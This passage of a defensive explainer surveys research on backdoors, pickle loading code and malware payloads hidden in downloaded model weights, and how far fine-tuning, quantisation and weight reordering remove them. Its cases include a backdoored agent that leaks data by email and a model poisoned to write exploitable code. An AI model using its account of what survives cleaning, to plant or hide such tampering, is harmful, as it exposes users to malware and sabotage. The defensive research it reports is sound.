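# Removing backdoors and hidden payloads from downloaded AI models by fine-tuning and retraining, and why non-experts struggle to do it

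## What can be hidden in a downloaded model

People who run AI models on their own machines usually download ones that someone else has trained. Public sites host millions of these models, and almost anyone can upload one. A downloaded model can therefore contain things its user doesn't want: instructions that run when the file is opened, a program stored among the model's numbers, or a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Cleansing a model means removing these things while keeping the model useful. The obvious remedy is more training, since training is how a model changes, but how well it works depends heavily on what was hidden and where.

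### What a model file holds

Most downloaded AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, and they make up most of the model's file. A model whose weights anyone can download and change is called an open-weight model.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers. A training program feeds examples through the network, measures how far each output lies from the desired one (the loss), and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would reduce that loss. It nudges all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch of examples. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step of training is

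θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. After a very large number of these steps the result is a list of millions or billions of numbers, with no comments or labels. A blog post from a code-security company, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), draws the contrast with ordinary software. An analyst with the right tools can take a compiled program apart and arrive at a full description of what it does. Nobody can do anything close to that with a model's weights.

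The maker of a trained model shares it by saving it to a file. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025), this file can hold the architecture (the order of the model's calculations), the weights, and the state of the optimiser (the records needed to resume training later). Many files omit some of these parts. Some files can restore a whole working model with a single command, while others contain only weights, so the user has to supply the rest of the program.

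*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between formats that describe a model as plain data and formats that store program objects directly. Pickle, Python's standard module for saving objects, is of the second kind, and an unrestricted pickle file can run whatever instructions its author put there when somebody opens it. Many people are exposed to this risk, because 88.3% of practitioners in a 2022 survey cited in the paper named Python as their main programming language. PyTorch, one of the most popular frameworks for building models, saves them with pickle, though its weights-only setting restricts what the file can import.

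Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of data, computing power, time and expertise, as Nabeel and Starov point out. People use strangers' models mostly because adapting a finished one takes far less of each. Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing models, held over 2.1 million of them when Digregorio and colleagues surveyed it.

### Loading code, payloads and backdoors

Malicious loading code consists of instructions that run when a program opens the model file. A typical example is the reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer open a connection to the attacker's, so that the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine from a distance. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a model on Hugging Face that carried one. Code of this kind needs very little in order to do harm: a user who opens the file, and software that lets the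 stored instructions run. The weights can be entirely ordinary, and the model may never have to answer a single question. (Such code can also wait until the user asks for a first prediction, as in the test models that Nabeel and Starov built. That makes little difference to the victim.)

Further training can't stop hidden code that runs when a model is loaded, because the model has to be loaded before it can be trained.

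A payload is a file or program that someone has stored in a model's weights as data. According to Nabeel and Starov's summary, two lines of research, EvilModel and MaleficNet, showed that malware can be stored in the weights with minimal effect on the model's performance. The payload does nothing on its own, because the network only uses the altered weights in its calculations and never executes them as a program. To cause harm, an attacker also has to get code onto the victim's computer that reads the weights, reassembles the file and runs it.

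A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has learned and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. For example, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their partners produced language models that write ordinary text until a short trigger phrase appears in the input, and then write gibberish. They tested the models on 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger added at the end. A backdoor is stored in the same weights that produce the model's normal answers, so there is no separate program for an antivirus scanner to find.

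The trigger can also be a context rather than a strange word. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration on the blog of the security company AISLE, Mada made models misbehave when they worked on a certain body of code and behave normally elsewhere. Mada did this to five open-weight models of different designs and called the tampering simple and reliable whatever the model's architecture or origin. A user who never works on that code would have no reason to suspect anything.

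A backdoor does damage only if its trigger reaches the model and a person or program acts on the output. A backdoor that only produces gibberish is a nuisance, but one in an agent, a model that can use tools without asking each time, can do more harm. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experimental model built by David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin. While working on drug-development tasks, it leaked data through its email tool without warning the user. The behaviour was already in the weights and did not come from a malicious instruction in a web page or document. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same danger for coding agents, where a poisoned dataset or a poisoned saved copy of a model can let an attacker run commands on the machine.

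All three can occur together in one file. For example, a download might contain a payload along with loading code that acts as the helper the payload needs.

### What "retraining" means

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, starting from its current weights and using the same update step as the original training. When the new data are examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Clean data are training examples that contain neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour.

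Retraining from scratch replaces the old weights with random ones and trains the model again. This removes any payload or backdoor that depended on the old weights, although a poisoned training set could reintroduce a backdoor. It also defeats the purpose of downloading the model, because the user keeps only the architecture, which is often public anyway, and has to pay for the training.

Many papers on this subject use "retraining" to mean continued training from the existing weights. A reader advised to "retrain the model on clean data" may think this means training from scratch and expect the guarantee that brings, when the method tested needs much less computation and offers no such guarantee. When a result about "retraining" looks surprising, it is worth checking whether training started from the existing weights or from scratch.

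Fine-tuning a large model in full is expensive, because the training program has to adjust every weight and keep track of each one. A common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices beside them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number. Take a table of 4,096 by 4,096. It holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, the two added matrices hold 65,536 between them, which is about 0.4% as many. The saving is why LoRA is popular with people who have modest hardware. It also means that every number in W, including any that somebody tampered with, stays exactly as it arrived unless the user later adds BA into W and saves the sum.

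Two other operations, pruning and quantisation, change weights without training. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Many people run quantised models because the full version does not fit on their machine.

To measure whether a backdoor is still there, researchers mostly use the attack success rate, or ASR:

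ASR = (triggered inputs on which the backdoor acts) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

If a tester feeds a model 200 inputs containing the trigger and the hidden behaviour appears on 190 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. A defence should bring this close to zero while leaving the model performing about as well as before on ordinary inputs, since a model that outputs nothing useful would also have a low ASR. Computing an ASR requires the trigger, which is known to the researcher who planted the backdoor but not to someone who only downloaded the file.

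### What has turned up on public sites

Some models on public sites contain malicious loading code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports the largest recent count. It collected models from Hugging Face in the file types of PyTorch and Keras, another popular framework, excluded the roughly 12% that could not run fully without outside software, and tested the remaining 77,974. Its tool flagged 23 models, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running operating-system commands to opening reverse shells.

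That is roughly one model in 3,400. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* gives an older figure of a similar order of magnitude, citing the security firm JFrog for 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. The two counts use different methods and different sets of files, so their agreement should not carry much weight. Neither number gives the risk of an average download, because both count every uploaded model equally, while users mostly want the well-known ones.

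*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* documents four malware samples, including the reverse-shell model. The researchers reported all four to Hugging Face, which took down the reverse-shell model within two days. They also notified Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's control server, and Amazon acted on the report.

All of this happened on Hugging Face even though, according to Digregorio and colleagues, the site runs every upload through an antivirus program, lists suspicious modules in pickle files, and uses scanners from two outside firms. Kaggle, another large site, has no publicly documented malware or pickle scanning for the models its users contribute. It relies mainly on standard file formats and on the isolation of its own cloud workspace, but that isolation doesn't protect someone who downloads the file to a laptop. PyTorch Hub fetches models from code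 repositories on GitHub rather than hosting them itself.

The counts are also likely to be too low. Nabeel and Starov argue that the scanners on the big sites rely largely on lists of suspect functions, and so miss harmful code built from functions meant for harmless tasks, such as printing or debugging. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading features that their makers promote as secure, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Even a scan with no false alarms, like the one with 23 hits, may have missed some malicious files, so its count is a minimum.

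There is no comparable tally for payloads or backdoors, and there appears to be no confirmed case of attackers spreading either one through the weights of a public model. The known examples come from research and demonstrations. PoisonGPT, which Mada mentions, was a tampered model that its makers put on a public site as a demonstration. Semgrep wrote on 10 July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models, but this leaves out the enormous number of models that are not widely used.

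The lack of known cases offers little reassurance, because a backdoor in a chat model is hard to detect. A scanner can catch malicious loading code because it makes the computer do something it should not, such as open a network connection, whereas a backdoor in a chat model only produces text. Semgrep says in the same post that nobody has a reliable way to detect such a backdoor, and in February 2026 Microsoft was still describing its research as groundwork for a practical scanner. Backdoored models could therefore be circulating unnoticed, but the difficulty of detecting them is not evidence that they are common.

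Putting a backdoor in a model can take little money or time. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear did it to an open-weight model in about an hour, for less than 100 dollars. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep. She described the experiment in posts on X, and the technology press covered it, including Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). According to Antipov, the altered model regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even for new requests and in subject areas that were new to it. In an earlier trial she had changed only the model's coding style, and the model kept the new style even when directly told to return to the old one.

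This was a demonstration by one practitioner, and Antipov's report says only that the behaviour occurs "regularly", without giving an attack success rate. It also names no narrow trigger, so the behaviour may be closer to a general bad habit than to a backdoor in the strict sense. The report doesn't mention any attempt to train the flaw out, which would have been the interesting part for cleansing. Even so, a hobbyist could carry out this kind of tampering at that price and in an hour.

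Paxton-Fear also said that larger models took the change more easily than small ones. A larger and more careful study, which looked at original training instead, found that bigger models were no harder to backdoor. Davies and Gal (2025) summarise this joint work by their Oxford group, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The same few hundred malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters and in one with 13 billion, even though the bigger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data.

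## Files stored in the weights and whether fine-tuning destroys them

Payloads are easier to study than backdoors because a researcher can measure exactly how much of a payload survives further training. The researcher stores a file in a model's weights, trains the model further, then reads the file back and compares it with the original bit by bit. If only half the bits match, nothing useful is left, since random guessing would do as well. Most files become useless long before the match falls that low. A compiled program needs near-perfect recovery (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026, *GrayShield*), while a simple script can tolerate some damage.

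Whether fine-tuning destroys a file stored in the weights depends mostly on how the attacker stored it. Fine-tuning easily destroys a plain copy, but it usually fails to destroy one stored with a lot of redundancy.

### Why a plain copy is fragile

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the scale of the number) and the remaining 23 hold its digits. In this format 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so the distance to the next number the computer can represent is

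2⁻⁷ × 2⁻²³ = 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

Changing the lowest bits of a weight therefore makes almost no difference to the model's answers, which leaves room there for other data. But training changes those bits too. Suppose one update moves the weight by 0.00001, a plausible amount in fine-tuning. That is a thousandth of the weight's value, but it is also

0.00001 ÷ (9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 10,700

steps. It is like winding a car's mileage counter forward by 10,700: the leading digits hardly change and the last ones end up somewhere unrelated to where they were. In binary, an update of this size scrambles roughly the lowest 14 bits. Whatever file was in them is gone, and the model works as before.

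Early research on payloads mostly used plain copies of the files. The first well-known project, StegoNet, appeared in 2020. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image-recognition network, reducing its accuracy by no more than 1%. They uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of the 58 programs flagged them. They acknowledged that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing the model would break the stored file. They expected professionals to be able to do this, but warned that other users might still be exposed.

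Later tests confirmed the weakness. In *Do You Trust Your Model?*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024) stored the same malware in an image network using StegoNet's technique and two versions of EvilModel's. Even limited fine-tuning destroyed all three copies. Foundjem and colleagues measured the damage in four models of 86 to 125 million weights, two for text and two for images. After fine-tuning on 256 clean examples, about 55% of the payload's bits were still correct, compared with the 50% expected from chance. A compiled program with 45% of its bits wrong would not run. The result was probably slightly above chance because the payloads also occupied higher bits, which small updates change less often.

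Fine-tuning is less likely to destroy a file stored in the 16-bit formats that many language models use. In bfloat16, for example, the closest values to 0.01 are about 0.00006 away, so an update of 0.00001 can be lost in rounding and leave the stored number unchanged. Whether the number changes then depends on how far the weight moves over the whole training run. A very short or gentle run could leave many weights, and the data in them, untouched.

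### Frozen layers and LoRA

Fine-tuning can damage a hidden file only if it changes the weights that store the file. People who adapt a downloaded model often freeze most of its layers, leaving those weights unchanged, and train only the last few. A file in a frozen layer therefore survives intact. Wang and colleagues froze the layer that held their malware and trained the rest of the network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) to recover some of the accuracy lost when they embedded the malware. They then extracted the malware and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file does. Every hash matched the original.

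The same goes for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged unless the user later merges the trained additions into them. Many people keep those additions in a separate file, which leaves the payload intact. Even a merge may miss the payload, because many people apply LoRA to only some of a model's weight tables, and the others stay as they were.

*MEASER* (2025), an attack paper, tested whether payloads survive fine-tuning in four language models, and its results fit this account. LoRA badly damaged plain payloads when it covered the weights that held them, which makes sense only if the experimenters read those weights after adding in the LoRA changes. P-tuning, which trains extra input values and doesn't change the weights, altered no payload bits.

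Fine-tuning of any kind also saves a new copy of the model, so the original download keeps its payload until the user deletes it.

### Payloads stored with redundancy

An attacker who expects some damage can store the file with redundancy. Suppose someone dictates a list of yes-or-no answers over a bad telephone line, and the listener mishears one answer in five. If the speaker reads the list nine times and the listener keeps whichever version of each answer they heard most often, only about 2% of the final answers will be wrong, but the message will take nine times as long. Error-correcting codes, which phones and disks use, apply the same principle more efficiently.

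A neural network with millions of weights has plenty of room to store a small file redundantly, because the file needs only a tiny part of the space. Redundancy also protects well against fine-tuning, which moves each weight slightly in a direction unrelated to the payload. These small errors tend to cancel out when a program combines many weights to read the file.

MaleficNet, which Hitaj and co-authors introduced in 2022 and extended in the 2024 paper, stores payloads this way. To see how well the payloads last, the team tracked the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the payload's signal with that of the model's own weights, which act as noise. At 0 decibels (dB) the two are equally strong, and above that the payload is recoverable.

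They put one malware sample, Stuxnet, into several image networks and then trained each network for a new task. In VGG11, a network they moved from a dataset with ten picture categories to one with a hundred, the payload's signal-to-noise ratio dipped and then settled at about 7.5 dB, which means the signal was still more than five times as strong as the noise. The other networks followed the same pattern. Early in fine-tuning the updates are large and the ratio drops, but as the model gets better at its new task the updates shrink and the ratio levels off.

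Training for several tasks in a row didn't remove the payload either. One network learned to tell cats from dogs, then to sort pictures into a hundred categories, then into ten. Each task lowered the ratio a little, with harder tasks lowering it more, but the researchers could still recover the whole file at the end. They think it would take many varied tasks to make the payload unreadable, though they are extrapolating from at most three tasks and one malware sample. The result still means that ordinary fine-tuning for a new task can't be counted on to remove this kind of payload.

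### A test by defenders

Hitaj and colleagues were demonstrating an attack, so they had reason to look for conditions in which it lasts. In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues tried to destroy MaleficNet's payload without harming the model.

The experiments used five sizes of ResNet, a common family of image-recognition networks, trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. The payloads ranged from 100 to 10,240 bytes. The paper tested three treatments: further training for 1, 5, 25 or 50 epochs, pruning between 5% and 95% of the weights, and its own method, which shuffles the order of the weights. It calls the first treatment "retraining", but that training started from the existing weights.

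| Treatment | Payload destroyed | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, 1 epoch | 0 of 5 networks | 97–100% |
| Further training, 5 epochs | 0 of 5 | 97–100% |
| Further training, 25 epochs | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Further training, 50 epochs | 1 of 5 | 99–100% |
| Pruning 5–25% of weights | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Pruning 50% | 0 of 5 | 97–100% |
| Pruning 75% | 3 of 5 | 76–93% |
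| Pruning 90% | 4 of 5 | 13–43% |
| Pruning 95% | 4 of 5 | 13–22% |
| Reordering the weights | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Further training destroyed the payload in one of 20 combinations, the 50-epoch run on ResNet50. This exception is odd because ResNet50 is the middle-sized network, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues don't explain it. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025), which rebuilt MaleficNet models with larger, real malware samples, offers a possible reason. The payload's signal started at 1.3 to 2.2 dB in ResNet50, compared with roughly 4 to 8 dB in three other image networks. If the payload in Torpmann-Hagen's ResNet50 was similarly weak, it would have taken the least further weakening to destroy. One success at the longest training setting is still of little use to a defender, who can't know in advance which model it will work on.

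Pruning did worse than the table suggests, because it destroyed payloads only at levels that also ruined the network. Most of the networks that lost 90% of their weights were not much more accurate than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes. The smallest network, ResNet18, kept its payload even after losing 95% of its weights, by which point it had only 22% of its original accuracy.

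The test covers one family of networks and one type of task. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also leave open whether adapting a model to a very different dataset would damage the hidden file more than they saw. The multi-task runs by Hitaj and colleagues suggest that it would do somewhat more damage, but not enough to destroy the file.

### Why reordering works

Reordering succeeded in every case and did not reduce accuracy. It relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary.

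Take a layer with three neurons whose outputs for some picture are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. Each neuron has its own row of weights. If someone shuffles the rows, the same three outputs come out in a different order, perhaps 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. If the program then puts them back in the original order before passing them on, the next layer receives exactly what it would have received anyway. In symbols, the layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is its input and b is a list of constants. Let P be the operation that shuffles the rows and Pᵀ the one that undoes it. Then

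Pᵀ(PWx + Pb) = PᵀP(Wx + b) = y

because shuffling and then unshuffling changes nothing. The equation holds for every input, so the model's function stays the same.

Randomly shuffling a layer's neurons moves the weights to different positions in the file. The program that extracts a payload has to read the weights in a known order, so after the shuffle it reads the wrong ones. An error-correcting code can cope with numbers that are slightly off, but not with nearly every number being swapped for an unrelated one. Trying every order is also infeasible, since a layer with only 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

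Shuffling the weights slows the model down because the program has to undo the shuffle at every layer each time the model runs. This added 26% to the running time of the smallest network and 48% to that of the largest, and loading took at most about a third of a second longer. Shuffling fewer weights reduces the slowdown. Shuffling about 25% was enough to corrupt the payload in the larger networks, while the smaller ones needed around 75%. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise shuffling as many weights as the user has time for, because an attacker might be able to reconstruct a partly damaged payload.

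Gilkarov and Dubin avoid the slowdown by making the next layer expect the new order. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers and σ is the simple function applied to each number between them, then

W₂Pᵀ · σ(PW₁x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x)

so a tool can shuffle the rows of the first table, shuffle the columns of the second to match, and save the result as an ordinary model. Nothing has to be undone when the model runs.

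They tried this on four image networks and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Accuracy on the image task stayed the same in three networks and fell by 0.002 percentage points in the fourth. The payload's signal-to-noise ratio fell below 0 dB in every case, to between −8.7 and −56.1 dB in the image networks but only to between −0.9 and −2.1 dB in the language model. They also added random noise to the weights of the image networks. Mild noise did not affect the payload, and noise strong enough to destroy it also destroyed the model.

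### Gaps in reordering

One reason for the narrow margin in the language model may be that NeuPerm moved only about 60% of its weights, leaving out the embeddings, the large tables that turn words into numbers at the start of a language model. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) stored payloads in different parts of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and applied NeuPerm's shuffles. The shuffles removed every payload from one main type of layer and none from the embeddings. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, they removed a MaleficNet payload 77% of the time. NeuPerm can shuffle only four blocks of weights in those layers, and a random shuffle of four blocks quite often leaves two of them in place.

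Their own version fixes both problems by applying one shuffle consistently through the whole model, including the embeddings, and using only shuffles that move every element. In every trial, this moved all the weights and removed the payload, for all four storage techniques they tested and in all three parts of the model.

The reordered language models behaved slightly differently from the originals. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. At TinyLlama's usual 16-bit precision, the original and reordered models agreed on the most likely next word at 98.7% of positions. At 32-bit precision they agreed at every position, which confirms that rounding caused the difference. The mildest 8-bit quantisation in the comparison, which many users readily accept, changed TinyLlama more than reordering did and had a similar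 effect on a larger model, Mistral 7B.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that reordering may not stay effective, because an attacker could store a payload in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the weights, although the simple ways of doing this leave much less room for the file. Wood and Stringer found that the order of the weights can itself carry a hidden file. Another random shuffle erases such a file, but only if it covers the parts of the model where the file was, which is a further reason to shuffle the whole model. Gilkarov and Dubin add that some network designs can't be reordered at all, though these are not popular.

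Each new model design also needs its own version of the tool, written by someone who knows how the design's layers connect. Gilkarov's public code for *NeuPerm* covers five models, requires a working Python setup, and has a licence that forbids commercial use.

### Quantisation and other cures

Quantisation works well against plain payloads because it discards the low bits where they are stored. When Foundjem and colleagues rounded weights to 8 bits, the share of correct payload bits fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

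The evidence conflicts on whether quantisation destroys payloads with redundancy. Hitaj and colleagues say that quantising a model after the attacker has stored the file can defeat MaleficNet, but they don't report a measurement. *MEASER* does, and found that payloads with strong redundancy, including MaleficNet's, survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation without a single wrong bit. The MaleficNet result is a poor guide because storing the payload had already wrecked the host models, so its signal was probably much stronger than an attacker could use without being noticed. But *MEASER*'s own payloads survived in models that still worked well. Quantisation is therefore a reasonable treatment for payloads without redundancy, but it is unreliable against payloads with strong redundancy.

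Quantising offers no protection if someone else did it before the user downloaded the model, because an attacker may have added the payload afterwards. Hitaj and colleagues stored payloads in a version of Llama 2 that already used 16-bit weights, with little effect on its test scores. They expect most people to download models that are already quantised.

Removing whole neurons works better than setting individual weights to zero because it deletes rows of weights and shifts everything after them in the file, so the extracting program looks for the payload in the wrong positions. Hitaj and colleagues report that this defeats MaleficNet as well as the older techniques. However, the user needs considerable skill, as well as data similar to the original training data to keep the model accurate. An attacker could also remove the spare neurons before storing the payload, so that any further removal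 would damage the model. Another option is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one's outputs without receiving its weights. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that distillation works but estimate that it takes nearly as many resources as training from scratch.

GrayShield, a tool built by Foundjem and colleagues, overwrites the low bits of the weights with its own pattern. They prove that no decoding method can recover a payload if a tool replaces every bit that holds it with unrelated data, however much redundancy the attacker used. In their tests, the share of correct payload bits fell to chance and model accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points. Overwriting took 54 milliseconds per model, compared with 13 seconds for fine-tuning. The proof covers only the bits that the tool overwrites, so a payload that also uses higher bits could survive. They tested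 GrayShield on 32-bit models of modest size and against several simpler forms of redundancy, but not against MaleficNet.

### Finding a payload first

*Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024) proposed a detector that learns to recognise altered weights from a small number of examples. Their later paper, *NeuPerm*, reports that such detectors, trained on plain payloads, also picked up MaleficNet, but that the training is complex and tied to a particular attack. Wood and Stringer conclude that a defender can't rely on detection, because a careful attacker can make a reordered model statistically indistinguishable from a clean one. They recommend reordering every model from an untrusted source, not just those that look infected. The reordering tool must read the weights without running any code that came with them, since that code could extract the payload before the cleaning starts.

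## Why training on clean data removes some backdoors and leaves others

Reordering the weights destroys a payload but leaves a backdoor intact, because the model still responds to every input, with or without the trigger, as it did before. To remove a backdoor, a defender has to change how the model behaves, usually by fine-tuning it on clean data.

Clean data never contain the trigger. A training program measures errors only on the examples it receives, so it never measures or corrects the model's response to the trigger. If a backdoor weakens during clean training, that is a side effect of changes the program made for other reasons. This side effect can remove a backdoor in a single pass through the data or leave it almost intact after a hundred passes.

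### What one training step does to a backdoor

Two losses matter in a backdoored model. The clean loss measures how far its outputs on ordinary inputs are from the right answers, and the backdoor loss measures how far its outputs on triggered inputs are from what the attacker wanted. The backdoor works when the backdoor loss is low, so the defender wants to raise that loss.

Each loss has its own gradient, with one slope for each weight, and a clean training step moves the weights against the clean gradient. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give a formula for what this does to the backdoor:

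change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

As before, η is the step size, also called the learning rate. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients' numbers for each weight and adds the results. The formula leaves out terms that are negligible when the step is small.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its backdoor loss is (2, 1), and the gradient of its clean loss is (−3, 1). The dot product is 2 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −5, so one training step on clean data with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the backdoor loss by −0.1 × (−5) = +0.5, which weakens the backdoor even though no training example contained the trigger. The step raises the first weight by 0.3, which adds 0.6 to the backdoor loss, and lowers the second by 0.1, which subtracts 0.1.

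Now suppose the backdoor gradient is (2, 0) and the clean gradient is (0, −3), so their dot product is zero. The step changes only the second weight, and the backdoor depends only on the first. The model improves at its ordinary task, but the backdoor stays as strong as it was. Repeating the step won't weaken it as long as the two gradients have no weights in common.

In a real model, the product can be close to zero even when the backdoor and the ordinary task share weights. The clean gradient may be tiny because the model already gets nearly all the clean examples right, leaving little to correct. This is common because an attacker who wants people to download a model has to make it perform well.

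The backdoor gradient may also be tiny if the attacker trained the backdoor until its loss stopped falling. A small change to the weights then barely affects the backdoor loss. The effect of a larger change depends on the terms that the formula leaves out, which grow with the square of the distance the weights move. If the backdoor loss rises as 2d², where d is that distance, a move of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss and a move of 1 adds 2. Moving the weights further may therefore remove a backdoor that survives a short move.

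### Early tests on image and speech models

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs and gave it a backdoor that made it misread signs with a small sticker on them. The network classified only 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly. The researchers then retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might.

The retrained network was right about 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the sticker. A network that they adapted from an honest US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker thus cost the backdoored network 13.3 percentage points and the honest one 2.5. The backdoor had survived, though in a much weaker form. (The drop of 25% in the paper's summary matches a version of the backdoor that Gu and colleagues had deliberately strengthened.)

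This result is weaker evidence about training than it seems, because Gu and colleagues retrained only the last three layers. They left the earlier layers, which detect shapes and patterns, unchanged, which was a common way of adapting image networks. The neurons that responded to the sticker were in those unchanged layers, so they still responded to it in the Swedish network. The backdoor survived for the same reason that a payload survives in a frozen layer.

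Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested fine-tuning as a defence. They recreated backdoors in a face recogniser, a spoken-digit recogniser and a traffic-sign detector. The face recogniser's backdoor was triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses. They compared fine-tuning with pruning, in which they removed the neurons least active on clean inputs until accuracy had dropped by about 4%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each treatment.

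| Task | No treatment | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone removed one backdoor completely, roughly halved another and hardly affected the third. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same or rose slightly in all three cases, so a user who checked only that could not have told whether the backdoor was gone.

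Liu and colleagues attributed the failures to dormant neurons. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean example, the gradients for its weights are also zero, so training doesn't change them. A backdoor that relies on such neurons is a real instance of the second example above, where the product is zero.

Their own results only partly support this explanation. The face network also had neurons that responded to the sunglasses and were otherwise inactive, yet fine-tuning removed its backdoor entirely. One likely reason is that dormant neurons receive their input from earlier layers, which clean pictures do activate, so training can still change that input.

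Liu and colleagues also built a second set of backdoors that used the same neurons as the ordinary task, to test whether an attacker could evade pruning. Pruning no longer worked, and in the face network, accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor failed. Fine-tuning should work better against these backdoors, because clean data now activate the neurons they use. It did for traffic signs, where the ASR fell from 90% to 42%. For spoken digits the ASR fell from 78% to 52%, so fine-tuning did slightly worse than it had against the original backdoor.

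They recommended pruning followed by fine-tuning, but the combination has not worked against every backdoor. A paper published five years later, discussed below, tested it on ten backdoors. One still had an ASR of 79% and another had 68%, and fine-tuning alone did better against both.

### Text classifiers

Kurita and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in BERT, a general language model that people widely used for sorting texts, survives when a user adapts the model to a particular job. The triggers were rare, meaningless strings of letters, and the job was to separate positive film reviews from negative ones.

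After ordinary fine-tuning, adding a trigger to a negative review made the model call it positive 100% of the time. An untampered model made that mistake on 4.2% of the same reviews. On reviews without a trigger the two models were almost equally accurate, at 92.3% and 92.9%.

Kurita and colleagues designed the attack behind those figures to survive fine-tuning. A more ordinary backdoor also kept a 100% success rate when the attacker had the same reviews that the user later trained on. When the attacker had only a different collection of film reviews, the ordinary backdoor dropped to 14.5%, while the specially designed one stayed at 100%. The designed attack was less effective against a spam filter, where it worked on no more than about 60% of messages, perhaps because spam contains so many obvious signs of being spam.

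The choice of rare triggers fits the gradient explanation well. Training barely changes a word's embedding if the word hardly ever occurs in the data. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word.

By 2021, researchers were generally pessimistic about fine-tuning as a defence. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) concluded that it could lower the attack success rate (ASR) in some cases but was usually unsatisfactory on its own.

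### The case that fine-tuning is enough

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argued the opposite and separated three situations that earlier papers had often mixed together.

In one experiment, the user downloaded an encoder, a network that turns pictures into general-purpose descriptions, and adapted it to a specific task. With the encoder frozen, its backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8%. When the user trained all the layers, the ASR fell to 12.7% within one epoch. The task had ten categories, so random guessing would have picked the attacker's category about 10% of the time.

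In another case, the user downloads a finished classifier and adapts it to new categories. Ordinary fine-tuning worked fairly well here. The success rate of the BadNets attack, which uses a small visible patch as its trigger, fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs.

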